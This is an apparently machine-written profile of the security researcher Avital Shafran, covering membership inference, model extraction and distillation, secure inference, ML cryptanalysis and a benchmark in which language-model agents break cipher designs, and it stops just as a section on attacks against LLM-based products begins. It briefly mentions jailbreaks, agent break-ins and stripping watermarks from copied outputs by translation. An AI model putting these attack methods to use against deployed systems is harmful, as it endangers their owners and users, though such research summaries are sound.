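# Avital Shafran: Career and Research in Machine Learning Security

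## Who is Avital Shafran, and how did she come to work on AI security?

Avital Shafran is a computer scientist who studies the security of machine learning systems and the overlap between machine learning and cryptography. As of December 2026, she is a postdoctoral researcher in Florian Tramèr's Secure and Private AI Lab (SPY Lab) at ETH Zurich. She earned her doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem under Shmuel Peleg, who works in computer vision, and Gil Segev, who works in cryptography. Her papers, all co-authored, cover information leaks from trained models, ways to run models on private data, the use of machine learning for code-breaking, and attacks on software built around large language models.

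### What machine learning security studies

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers usually judge such a system by how it performs on typical inputs, while security researchers care about the worst case. They assume that somebody wants to make the system fail or extract something its owner meant to keep private, and they build the attack themselves to see whether it works. SPY Lab says it usually works this way, with the eventual aim of making systems safer.

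Calling a system secure or broken means little without a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Cryptographers have long experience writing these down. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the most common one for ciphers is the chosen-plaintext model, in which the attacker can ask the defender to encrypt any text under a fixed, unknown key, as often as it likes, and sees each result. An attack that works under this model may still be impractical. The best attacks on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, start from 2<sup>105</sup> such requests, far more than anyone could make. Cryptographers use these attacks to measure the cipher's strength, and they don't endanger the people who rely on it.

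*Black-box access* is the ability to send inputs to a machine learning system and see its outputs, without seeing its internals. Anyone who types into a commercial chatbot has it, while the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on its own servers. Someone who downloads an open model also has the weights and can study them directly. An attack that needs only black-box access is more worrying than one that needs the weights, because more people can try it.

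### Training and collaborators

Shafran's first two papers date from 2021, and she wrote both with researchers at the Hebrew University. One, with Segev, Peleg and Yedid Hoshen, who researches computer vision and deep learning there, drew on both her supervisors' fields. It is about secure inference, which uses cryptography to run a provider's model on a user's input without revealing the input to the provider or the model to the user. The other, with Peleg and Hoshen, is about membership inference, which means working out whether a particular item was in a model's training data.

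Shafran made two research visits during her doctorate. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Avital Shafran*, a short biography from the philanthropy that gave her a postdoctoral award, she went to the Vector Institute in Toronto to work with Nicolas Papernot on adversarial machine learning, and to Cornell Tech in New York to work with Thomas Ristenpart on the connections between machine learning and cryptography. Papernot studies the security and privacy of machine learning. In 2024, he and Shafran published a paper with Ilia Shumailov and Murat Erdogdu on model extraction, which means building a copy of a model from its responses to queries. ML Anthology's *Shafran, Avital* lists the paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

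Ristenpart works on computer security and applied cryptography. He, Segev, Eran Malach and Stefano Tessaro co-wrote Shafran's 2024 paper on whether code-breaking by machine learning has built-in limits. It appeared at CRYPTO, one of the main cryptography conferences. The paper is theoretical, whereas her earlier ones rest on experiments and mostly appeared at machine learning venues.

Shafran wrote her two papers about systems built on language models with Vitaly Shmatikov, a security and privacy researcher also at Cornell Tech, and Roei Schuster, who works on the security of machine learning. The first shows how a planted document can stop a question-answering system from answering. The second, which Ristenpart also co-wrote, is about tricking the component that decides whether a query goes to a cheap or an expensive model. *Avital Shafran*, a publication list drawn from a computer science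 database, lists the first paper under the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium and the second under January 2025.

Shafran's Israeli Women's Postdoctoral Award from Schmidt Sciences is dated 2024 and lists ETH Zurich as her institution. She was still a doctoral student in late August of that year, so she moved to Zurich after that. Her host there, Florian Tramèr, came to machine learning from computer security. He took his doctorate at Stanford under the cryptographer Dan Boneh and then spent a year at Google Brain. In Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*, he says he now studies the worst-case behaviour of large language models from the attacker's side. Schmidt Sciences also supports him through a separate programme on the science of AI safety, according to its page *Florian Tramèr*.

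### Talks and public roles

On 28 August 2024, Shafran spoke about the CRYPTO paper *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?* at Stanford's security seminar. The abstract is purely technical and describes a theorem about two kinds of attacker, one that handles data samples directly and one that learns only through gradients, the signals used to adjust a neural network in training.

That December she was one of eight organisers of *Red Teaming GenAI*, a workshop at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, preferably before release, to find out how it can do harm. The schedule included papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), a talk by Jonas Geiping on when attacks on language models matter at all, and one by Max Kaufmann on red teaming in government. Shmatikov was an invited speaker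 and Schuster sat on the panel.

In June 2026 Shafran chaired a session on securing agents, which are language models that act for a user by running programs, browsing or sending messages. The session was part of the Real World AI Security conference, a new annual meeting of academic researchers and people who defend deployed products (Stanford Security Lab, *The Real World AI Security conference 2026*, 2026). Her session had two talks, according to the programme (Stanford Security Lab, 2026). Johann Rehberger gave a keynote on what he had learned from breaking into coding agents and agents that operate a computer, and Illia Polosukhin of the company Near.ai spoke on building secure personal agents. Several of Shafran's co-authors also took part in the conference. Papernot gave a keynote on computer worms that use AI agents to adapt, and Shmatikov gave one on the harm that helpful agents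 can do.

Outside her papers, Shafran does not appear to have published views on AI risk or policy.

### The Zurich paper: CryptanalysisBench

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a paper from her time in Zurich, appeared a month after the Stanford conference. It measures how well language models can do cryptanalysis, the search for attacks on cryptographic schemes. She and Lukas Fluri, also at ETH Zurich, contributed equally. Their co-authors are Tramèr, the cryptographers Orr Dunkelman and Eyal Ronen, and three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models: Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Milad Nasr. They wanted to measure this ability for two reasons. Standards bodies could use capable models to look for attacks on a candidate scheme before anyone relies on it. But a model that outdid human experts could also threaten ciphers already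 built into hardware, which take years to replace.

The benchmark has 191 tasks, each built on one real scheme. Most of the schemes were entries in four competitions that the US standards agency NIST held to choose national standards. Nobody planted weaknesses in them, which sets the tasks apart from the puzzles in most earlier tests of this kind.

Each task amounts to a threat model implemented as a running program. The AI agent gets the scheme's full source code and an isolated machine. A separate program holds the secrets and answers only the queries that the rules of a "security game" allow. In one game, the agent may ask for the decryption of any message except the one it has to crack. It has two hours to submit a script that can win on its own against fresh secrets. In some games the script has to choose between two possible answers, and random guessing would be right half the time.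 The script must win at least 17 of 20 rounds of these games, which random guessing would achieve about once in a thousand attempts.

Forty-nine of the schemes have known practical breaks. Of the five models in the main comparison, the weakest was GLM-5.2, which is openly downloadable and broke 32 of them. The strongest, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42. The other 142 schemes have no known attack fast enough to be practical, but the five models together broke 14 of these at full strength.

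That figure needs taking apart, as Fluri and colleagues do. Ten of the fourteen fell to bugs in the reference code, such as a pointer error that made a hash function skip parts of the message. Two more had gaps in their written specifications. Only two had a flaw in the design itself, and as far as the team knows nobody had reported either before:

- SpoC encrypts and authenticates data on small devices. It keeps an internal state that includes the secret key and scrambles it with a step that anyone can run backwards. When the message and its accompanying data are both empty, the SpoC-128 variant leaves out one scramble at the start. Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found that two queries, one with an empty message and one with a single block, expose the whole state after just one scramble. Undoing it yields the 128-bit key.
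- KINDI lets two parties agree on a secret key. Its designers dropped an expensive safety check, in which the receiver encrypts again what it has just decrypted, because they had a proof that only one ciphertext could lead to any given shared key. The proof was wrong. Slightly altered ciphertexts can lead to the same key, and Mythos 5 used the receiver's reactions to such alterations to work out its long-term secret.

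The team also tested weakened versions of the 142 schemes, with shorter keys or fewer rounds of scrambling. Mythos 5 broke at least one version of 61 schemes, and GLM-5.2 did so for 24. Eight or nine of each model's successes came from the weakening process damaging a scheme in ways unrelated to its design.

It is hard to tell whether the models derived the attacks on the 49 schemes with known breaks or reproduced them from their training data, since those attacks are in print. The best control is AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, because an efficient attack on its core appeared in May 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. The attacker sees outputs that the scheme computes from one secret and many different public values, and the secret is harder to recover when there are fewer of these values. Some models recovered it with 25 values or more, using a simpler method than the published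 one. None succeeded with 15 or 11, and none rediscovered the published method at any level. The failure at 11 is weak evidence of a real limit, because the published attack itself takes about thirty-three hours there. The failure at 15 is stronger evidence, because the published attack takes only about one hour.

When the team gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, its score on the schemes with known breaks rose from 42 to 47. On tasks built on the other 142 schemes, including weakened versions, it won 57 that it had lost with two hours and lost 12 that it had won. In roughly 49 of those 57, the model had already found the weakness in the shorter run and needed only more time to build the attack or let it finish. The two-hour scores therefore probably understate what a patient attacker could do with the same model.

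Three of the authors work for the company whose model came first, and the team had access to Mythos 5 only through them. This matters less than it would with human graders, because a script either wins its game or fails. A bigger weakness is that the ranking leaves out GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which may have done as well or better, because their safeguards blocked the tests.

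## What can an outsider learn from a trained model?

Anyone with black-box access to a model can collect its outputs and study them. Two of Shafran's papers, one from 2021 on membership inference and one from 2024 on model extraction, are about what an outsider can learn this way.

### Membership inference on models that output images

An outsider may be able to tell whether a particular example was used to train a model. Training adjusts the model to do well on its training examples in particular, so its errors on them tend to be smaller than on new examples of the same kind. A photographer could use this to show that a company trained on her pictures without permission. An insurer could also use it to find out that a patient's scan helped to train a tumour-detection model, which the patient may not want.

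In image classifiers, which output a label, the gap is often too small to help an attacker much. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2021) attacked classifiers trained on standard image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The best attacks of the time could not combine high accuracy with few false alarms, even when the attacker was given several advantages. A classifier with ten categories returns at most ten numbers, and a good one gives nearly the same confident answer for a cat image from its training data as for any other cat image.

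In *Membership Inference Attacks Are Easier on Difficult Problems* (2021), Shafran, Peleg and Hoshen studied models that output whole images. Some did image translation, which turns one kind of picture into another, such as a street map into an aerial photograph. Others did semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a category such as road or tumour, and the tests included medical images. Models with larger inputs and outputs were more vulnerable to membership inference.

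Part of the reason is that there is more to compare. A colour image 256 pixels square contains 196,608 values, and an attacker can check each of them against the true picture. The task also leaves more room for memorisation, in which the model stores details of individual examples as well as general patterns. Many different photographs fit the same street map, so general patterns may be enough to put a roof in the right place, but they can't supply its exact shade or the car parked beside it. When a model gets such details right, the photograph was most likely in its training data.

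The attacker has an input image and its true output, and wants to know whether the model trained on this pair. The attacker sends the input to the model and averages the pixel-by-pixel differences between the model's output and the true output. This average is the *reconstruction error*, and a low value suggests that the pair was in the training data.

But the reconstruction error also depends on how hard the image is to reconstruct. A model may have a fairly high error on a crowded street that it trained on and a very low error on an empty field that it did not train on. An attacker who ranks images by reconstruction error alone will then mistake the field for the training image.

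Shafran and colleagues corrected for this with a second quantity, the *predictability error*, which estimates how hard a particular output is to predict from its input. They subtracted it from the reconstruction error to get a membership error:

membership error = reconstruction error − predictability error

A low membership error means the model did better than expected for a picture of that difficulty. The invented numbers below illustrate this.

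| Image | Reconstruction error | Predictability error | Membership error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, in the training data | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Easy, never seen | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

By reconstruction error alone, the easy image would be mistaken for the training image, because its error is 0.20 and the training image's is 0.30. The subtraction reverses the order and identifies the right image.

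Calculating the predictability error requires no training set, so the attack takes few resources. Attackers usually estimate how hard an example is for a model that hasn't seen it by training other models without that example, which requires similar data and a lot of computing.

The paper reports high AUC (area under the curve) scores across many benchmarks. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random training example above a random outside example, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. It is a sensible way to compare attacks, but a poor guide to whether a particular flagged image was in the training data. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 suspect images were in the training data, and an attack flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 800 images correctly and 4,950 incorrectly, so only about 14% of the flagged images were in the training data.

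*On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) raised this problem for attacks on classifiers and recommended adjusting each score for how hard the example is to classify. Shafran, Peleg and Hoshen had made a similar correction for images a year earlier.

### Membership inference since 2021

The most popular image generators are now diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Researchers still attack them by comparing an output with the original image. One method in the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) damages an image, has the model restore it, and compares the result with the original, because models restore their training images more consistently. *Noise as a Probe* (2026) hides traces of the suspect image in the starting noise and measures how closely the finished picture resembles that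 image. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) alters both the image and its text prompt, then examines how the model removes the noise.

Large language models are a harder case for the 2021 conclusion. Their outputs are large, since they assign a probability to every possible next word at each point in a text. If only output size mattered, membership inference on them should be easy.

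Some early results suggested that it was, with AUCs of around 0.8. But Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues explain in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) that many of those tests took their outside examples from after the model's training cutoff, so an attack could score well just by telling newer text from older text. The critics they cite include Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Tramèr (Shafran's host in Zurich), who wrote *Blind baselines beat membership inference attacks for foundation models* (2024). A blind baseline makes its guesses without using the model. In controlled tests, many of the attacks barely beat chance.

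Hayes and colleagues wanted to know whether the attacks were too weak or the task was too hard, so they ran a much stronger attack called LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack). They trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of web text, so that each passage was in the training data of about half the models. Comparing the two groups shows how well a model typically predicts a passage with and without having trained on it. The attacker then checks which group the target model more closely resembles. LiRA therefore also corrects for how hard each passage is to predict, but few attackers could train that many models. Across the whole study, the team trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters.

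LiRA clearly beat chance, but not by much. Its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 against models trained in the usual way, with a single pass over an amount of text suited to their size. Bigger models were not reliably easier to attack. The AUC was highest against the 85-million-parameter model and was 0.553 against the one with about a billion parameters.

Repeating the training data made more difference. When the team trained a 44-million-parameter model on half the text twice, instead of all of it once, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. With a 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. This probably explains much of the contrast with 2021, because developers of image-translation models typically trained them on fairly small datasets for many passes. A large output gives the attacker more to measure, but the attack only works if the model has memorised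 some of its training data.

The models tested had at most a billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's far larger models. When the amount of training text was fixed, vulnerability rose steadily with model size, so a developer who enlarges a model without adding data may make it leak more information.

Identifying a passage as training data also doesn't mean that an attacker can easily extract it from the model. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were in the training set. But Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to reproduce any of those 713 with meaningful probability. Even for the passage that was easiest to extract, an attacker who gave the model the opening would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the continuation.

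LiRA's reliability seems to have been overstated even on other models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA is nearly always right when it identifies an example as training data under the usual test conditions. It becomes much less reliable when the developers have taken standard steps against overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely), which do not reduce the model's accuracy, and when most of the candidates were not in the training data. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank examples by risk in an audit, but advises against relying on one run to pick out a small set of training examples. For the photographer with a copyright complaint, a high score would be a reason to investigate but weak proof by itself.

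### What an attacker saves by copying a model

In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many inputs, records its answers and trains a substitute on the resulting pairs. The owner of the original is usually called the victim. The obvious motive is to get a comparable model for less than it would cost to build one, and researchers had commonly assumed that the attacker saves the cost of both collecting and labeling data.

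Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) questioned that assumption in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, arguing that existing attacks implicitly depend on the attacker having data like the victim's. To copy a model that reads chest X-rays, for example, an attacker needs chest X-rays to send it. The attacker therefore still has to collect the data, and uses the victim's model only as a "labelling oracle" that supplies the right answer for each example.

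Suppose, using invented prices, that 50,000 suitable photographs cost $10,000 to collect and $2,500 to label by hand, while 50,000 queries to the victim cost $500. An attacker who needed no photographs would spend $500 instead of $12,500. One who needed them would spend $10,500 and save only $2,000. Both would also have to pay for the computing to train the copy. At prices like these, an attacker who needed photographs might reasonably decide to have them labeled by hand, which is legal.

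To test the argument, the team separated the effect of the attacker's starting data from that of the policy for choosing queries, which earlier evaluations had mixed together. The experiments included CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The starting data mattered more than anything else they examined, including the query policy. A policy could therefore look effective in a paper mainly because it was tested with good starting data.

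They also proposed a method for testing the policy by itself, using a victim model modified for the purpose. In the final version, Shafran et al. (2024) call on researchers to redefine the goal of extraction attacks.

The cost argument doesn't apply to every attacker. A hospital may own thousands of scans but lack the radiologists to label them, in which case labelling is the expensive part and the victim model's answers are valuable. Some attackers aren't trying to save money. They want a copy to practise on, because an input that fools the copy will often fool the original. The paper's claim is that attackers *often* fail to save on data, which allows for both cases.

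A year later, in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed attacks that copy image classifiers. They found that researchers still had no standard way to design or evaluate these attacks, which made it hard to tell whether the field was progressing. They proposed a common threat model and a framework for comparing attacks.

### Copying language models

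With language models, suitable inputs cost little because plausible questions are easy to find or write. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, list random words, Wikipedia text and questions about a particular field among the queries that earlier attackers sent. The answers cost more, since a "label" may now be a page of working on a mathematics problem, and paying experts to write millions of those would be very expensive. The attacker still saves mainly on labelling, as the 2024 paper predicted, but labelling is no longer a minor expense.

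The finding about query policy has held up better. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks under matched conditions. The victim was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each attack had 1,000 queries to train a copy that started as the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy in the table below is an average over six standard tests, and fidelity measures how closely the copy's responses to open-ended prompts resemble the victim's.

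| Attack | What the copy learns from | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Preferences for the victim's responses over the copy's own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD | The victim's responses, used directly | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Short answers picked out of the responses | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Responses to templates and follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Repeated comparisons of the victim's responses with the copy's | 57.41% | 0.289 |
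| GAD | A contest with a second network that judges responses | 55.80% | 0.148 |

SeqKD is the simplest method, and none of the more elaborate ones beat its accuracy by more than a negligible amount. Extra queries didn't reliably improve accuracy either. Between 100 and 10,000 queries, accuracy stayed about level for SeqKD, rose slightly for SODA, and fell for Model Leeching and QEDKS.

This agrees with the 2024 finding that a sophisticated attack adds little once the data is the same. It doesn't test the other half of that finding, that starting data matters most, because the comparison was designed to keep the source of the queries as constant as each method allowed. The copy also began as a capable assistant, so the accuracy figures alone don't show how much it gained from the victim.

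The strongest challenge to the idea that copying saves little comes from industry. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do it with their own models.

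That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint US advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. They wrote that distillation made development much faster and cut the cost of training a leading model. The techniques they list include collecting the models' step-by-step reasoning, the kind of answer that costs most to produce by hand.

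These accusations come from an injured company and its government, not from a controlled comparison of building a model with and without the copied answers. Still, it would make little sense to run millions of queries through thousands of fake accounts for a trivial saving. The accused companies already had large datasets, capable models and the computers to train them. That fits the 2024 paper's emphasis on what an attacker has beforehand, though the doubts it raises about the value of extraction now look out of date for language models.

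Data like the victim's can also make an attack hard to notice. In tests by Liu and colleagues, two detectors that monitor incoming queries recognised QEDKS by its templates and follow-up questions. They mostly could not distinguish normal traffic from SeqKD's queries, which came from a fixed pool of ordinary prompts and test questions. Defences that alter the victim's responses also worked inconsistently. One defence, ADS, degraded copies made with QEDKS but had little effect on those made with SeqKD or SODA.

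Some defences put a hidden statistical signal in a model's responses so that the owner can later recognise a copy trained on them. The signal often failed to carry over into the copy. When it did carry over, an attacker could weaken it by translating the responses into French and back before training, but this lowered the copy's quality. With a signal called Radioactivity, the translation cut the copy's accuracy from 58.05% to 48.62% and its fidelity from 0.377 to 0.088.

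## How has she combined machine learning with cryptography?

Secure inference keeps the user's input and the provider's model private while the model runs. The user still gets the result, so membership inference and model extraction remain possible. Shafran's first paper combining the two fields made secure inference more efficient. In her second, she and four co-authors studied the use of machine learning to break cryptography.

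### Secure inference and its most expensive step

In *Crypto-Oriented Neural Architecture Design*, Shafran, Segev and colleagues (2019) give the example of a hospital that wants an outside company to analyse its MRI scans. Privacy rules may stop the hospital from sending the scans, and the company doesn't want to hand over its model. Secure inference would let the hospital get a diagnosis without revealing the scans or the model, but it is slow. Shafran and her colleagues speed it up by changing the neural network rather than the cryptography. The paper appeared at the signal-processing conference ICASSP in 2021.

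One way to run a model on hidden data is *secret sharing*, in which the parties split every number into random-looking pieces. Suppose they keep only the last three digits of every sum. They could split 7 into 512 and 495, which add up to 1,007, and 20 into 900 and 120. Neither piece reveals anything alone. To add the two hidden numbers, each party adds its own pieces, without sending any messages, which gives 412 and 615. Those add up to 1,027, and the last three digits give the answer, 27.

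Multiplying hidden numbers takes a short exchange of messages between the parties. A network's convolutions consist of multiplications and additions, so they require fairly little communication. Activation functions require more. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An ordinary computer does this with almost no effort, but here neither party can tell from its own piece whether the hidden number is negative, so they need a much longer exchange to apply ReLU without learning the sign.

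A neural network needs activations because, without non-linear steps, its layers amount to a single linear calculation. When the team removed every activation from the building blocks of MobileNetV2, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, fell from 74.8% to 51.45%.

### Activating only some of the channels

The output of a convolution consists of *channels*, each a grid of numbers. A *partial activation layer* splits the channels into two groups, applies the activation to one group, and rejoins the groups.

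Shafran and colleagues work out the costs of a small layer under SecureNN, a protocol in which a third party helps by supplying randomness. The layer takes a colour image 32 pixels square and produces 16 channels of the same size. Its convolution takes 0.58 MB of messages and 2 rounds of communication. The output has 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 numbers, and each needs its own ReLU. At about 580 bytes each, the ReLUs take 9.5 MB, plus another 10 rounds. Applying ReLU to half the channels nearly halves the total:

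| ReLU applied to | Number of ReLUs | Messages | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 channels | 16,384 | 10.1 MB | 12 |
| 8 channels | 8,192 | 5.3 MB | 12 |
| No channels | 0 | 0.6 MB | 2 |

Halving the ReLUs doesn't reduce the number of communication rounds, because all the ReLUs in a layer run in parallel. So the team removed some activation layers completely where this reduced accuracy only slightly. They also replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small patch, with average pooling, which needs no messages. They replaced ReLU6, a version of ReLU that also caps numbers at 6, with ReLU, which takes half as much work.

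They tested these changes on three networks designed to run efficiently on ordinary hardware. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results before and after the changes.

| Network | Running time | Messages | Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 14.59 → 9.03 s | 327 → 150 MB | 393 → 232 | 92.49% → 91.87% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 24.37 → 14.88 s | 312 → 158 MB | 484 → 294 | 92.60% → 92.50% |
| MobileNetV2 | 41.01 → 17.11 s | 1,926 → 404 MB | 806 → 296 | 94.49% → 93.44% |

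Accuracy fell by about a point at most. On the harder CIFAR-100 it fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

Partial activation produced only part of the savings. In SqueezeNet, partial activation and removing whole activation layers cut the messages by 26%, and changing the pooling brought the cut to 54%. In MobileNetV2, the same two activation changes cut them by 68%, and replacing ReLU6 brought that to 79%. The channels without activations still contribute to accuracy, because the network did worse when the team narrowed it by deleting them.

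Because of limited computing resources, the team tested the method only on small images and scaled-down networks, so the results don't show how it would perform on a hospital's scans. The savings also depend on the protocol. In DeepSecure, which relies on a different cryptographic technique, convolutions add more overhead than ReLUs, so the best network design might be different.

Other researchers were also redesigning networks to suit the cryptography. The survey *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) groups the partial activation layer with two such designs. Bourse and colleagues used whole-number weights and an activation that keeps only a number's sign. Mishra and colleagues used an automated search to choose which ReLUs to replace with quadratic functions, which take less computation on encrypted data.

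### Attackers that see samples and attackers that see gradients

Cryptanalysts traditionally work with individual samples, such as a plaintext and its ciphertext. They can compare two samples or search for one with a useful property. Neural network training uses the data only through gradients. A gradient gives, for each of the model's parameters, how the model's error would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training averages gradients over many samples, which might lose the details that a cryptanalyst needs.

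Earlier experiments had made this a practical question. In 2019, Gohr trained a neural network to recognise pairs of ciphertexts whose plaintexts differed in a chosen way. It worked on the cipher Speck32/64 when he cut its 22 rounds of scrambling to 8 or fewer. In 2022, Wenger, Chen, Charton and Lauter trained a neural network to attack learning with errors (LWE), a mathematical problem that much of the newest encryption depends on.

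In *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?*, Shafran, Malach, Ristenpart, Segev and Tessaro compare two kinds of attacker that try to learn something from a set S of samples. Each sample is a pair (x, y), such as a plaintext and its ciphertext.

- A *sample-based adversary* receives S and can do any calculation on it.
- A *gradient-based adversary* never receives S. It submits a model h with parameters θ, along with a loss function ℓ that measures the model's error, and receives the average gradient over all the samples:

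g = (1/|S|) · Σ ∇<sub>θ</sub> ℓ(h(θ, x), y)

The gradient-based adversary also knows |S|, the number of samples. It can make many queries and choose a new model for each.

The main theorem is that a single gradient-based adversary can simulate every sample-based one with exactly the same output probabilities. In the basic version, x is n bits long and y is one bit. The simulator makes on the order of |S| · n gradient queries, takes on the order of |S| · n² steps, and runs the original attack once. Reading the samples alone takes about |S| · n steps, so the simulation is slower by at most a factor of n, ignoring constants. For 1,000 samples of 64 bits each, the simulator makes at most 128,000 queries.

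The converse is easy, because anyone with the samples can calculate the gradients. So the two kinds of attacker are equally powerful, apart from the overhead.

The theorem requires that no two samples have the same x, which can be ensured by numbering them. It also assumes that the attacker works from a fixed set of samples, so it does not cover adaptive attacks, where each request depends on earlier answers. Finally, the gradients must be precise enough to read individual samples from. Abbe and colleagues, whose earlier work inspired the proof, had shown that training with imprecise gradients is a weaker form of learning.

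### How the simulator recovers the samples

The simulator chooses models whose gradients contain the samples. Each query is about the samples whose x begins with a particular string of bits. The simulator builds a model whose gradient is x followed by a 1 if x begins with those bits, and all zeros otherwise. It uses a loss function that multiplies this gradient by 2 + y.

The query returns an average, so the simulator multiplies it by the number of samples to get a total. Each matching sample adds 2 or 3 to the last entry, depending on whether y is 0 or 1. A last entry of 0 means no sample has the prefix, 2 or 3 means one does, and 4 or more means several do. In that last case, the simulator tries two longer prefixes, one with a 0 added to the end and one with a 1.

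Suppose the search runs on three samples: x = 010 with y = 1, x = 011 with y = 0, and x = 110 with y = 1.

| Prefix | Last entry of the total | What the simulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 8 | Several samples, so try 0 and 1 |
| 0 | 5 | Several samples, so try 00 and 01 |
| 00 | 0 | No samples |
| 01 | 5 | Several samples, so try 010 and 011 |
| 010 | 3 | One sample: x = 010, y = 1 |
| 011 | 2 | One sample: x = 011, y = 0 |
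| 1 | 3 | One sample: x = 110, y = 1 |

For the prefix 1, the full total is (3, 3, 0, 3). The last entry is 3, so y must be 1. Dividing the other entries by 3 gives 1, 1, 0, which is x. After seven queries, the simulator has all three samples. It then runs the original attack on them and outputs the result.

This search must run one step at a time, which would slow down attacks that normally run on many computers at once. Shafran and her co-authors therefore designed a second simulator that can send all its queries together. It replaces the prefixes with random hash functions, which assign each x to a group. A query succeeds when the group it targets contains exactly one sample. The simulator may miss a sample, but extra queries make this as unlikely as the attacker wants. With 1,000 samples, about 332,000 queries reduce the chance of failure to one in a million.

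A third simulator uses gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. After each query, gradient descent changes the parameters by a fixed multiple of the gradient, so the attacker can't pick a new model each time. The simulator makes all its random choices in advance and stores them in the starting parameters, each with a marker showing whether gradient descent has used it. The samples accumulate in the parameters, and the attacker decodes them at the end. The team also adapted the second simulator to mini-batches, where each gradient is computed on only a random part of the data. Smaller batches require more queries.

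### Would ordinary training find an attack?

The simulator's models are built by hand to reveal the data, and querying them yields no information about the cipher. All the code-breaking happens afterwards, using an existing attack, so the theorem gives no reason to think that machine learning itself helps break ciphers. In the gradient-descent version, the step size is negative, so each update increases the loss that training would normally reduce. Shafran and her co-authors compare their simulators to malicious training algorithms that extract the whole training set.

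The theorem also doesn't break any cipher, because if the best classical attack on a cipher is too slow to run, so is its simulation. The authors conclude only that restricted access to samples does not inherently limit gradient-based methods, and they say it remains unclear how far machine learning can outperform classical cryptanalysis. Their framework doesn't directly cover hybrid attacks, which combine gradients with direct access to the samples, though they say it could if the rules on processing the data before and after training were looser.

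Evidence suggests that ordinary training should fail on LWE. In this problem, an attacker tries to find a secret list of numbers. The attacker has many random lists, each with a result computed by multiplying its entries by the matching entries of the secret list, adding up the products and a small random error, and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. In *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, Takhanov (2025) derived an upper bound on how much the gradient varies from one possible secret to another. If it hardly varies, training goes much the same way whatever the secret is. For uniformly random inputs and realistic sizes, the bound on the variance can be as small as 10<sup>−800</sup>.

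This is compatible with the simulation theorem because Takhanov averages over all possible inputs, whereas the simulator picks individual samples from a finite set. The bound also depends on how regular the model is, and an irregular one might still learn. The bound becomes much weaker when the inputs come from a narrower range, which may explain why recent machine learning attacks on LWE preprocess the samples to make them less random.

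Preparing the data has also helped against Speck32/64. In *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that a broad class of the patterns used in traditional attacks is learnable in sub-exponential time, which can still be far too slow in practice. Based on their analysis, they transformed the data before training and extended the neural network attack from 8 rounds to 9, the first improvement since Gohr's. The extended attack only detects a pattern in the ciphertexts, which is easier than recovering the key. The best conventional attack that Fluri and colleagues list reaches 14 of the 22 rounds but would take about 2<sup>61</sup> steps.

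The language models that Fluri and colleagues tested in 2026 avoid the restriction. The models were trained with gradients, but the attack scripts they write process individual samples directly. Claude Mythos 5 broke even the hardest of the benchmark's three weakened versions of Speck this way.

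## What did she and her co-authors find about systems built on language models?

Products built on a language model usually include other software. One component may fetch documents for the model to read, and another may choose which of several models answers a question. Shafran's two papers on such products show how an attacker can exploit these components.

### Blocking an answer with one document

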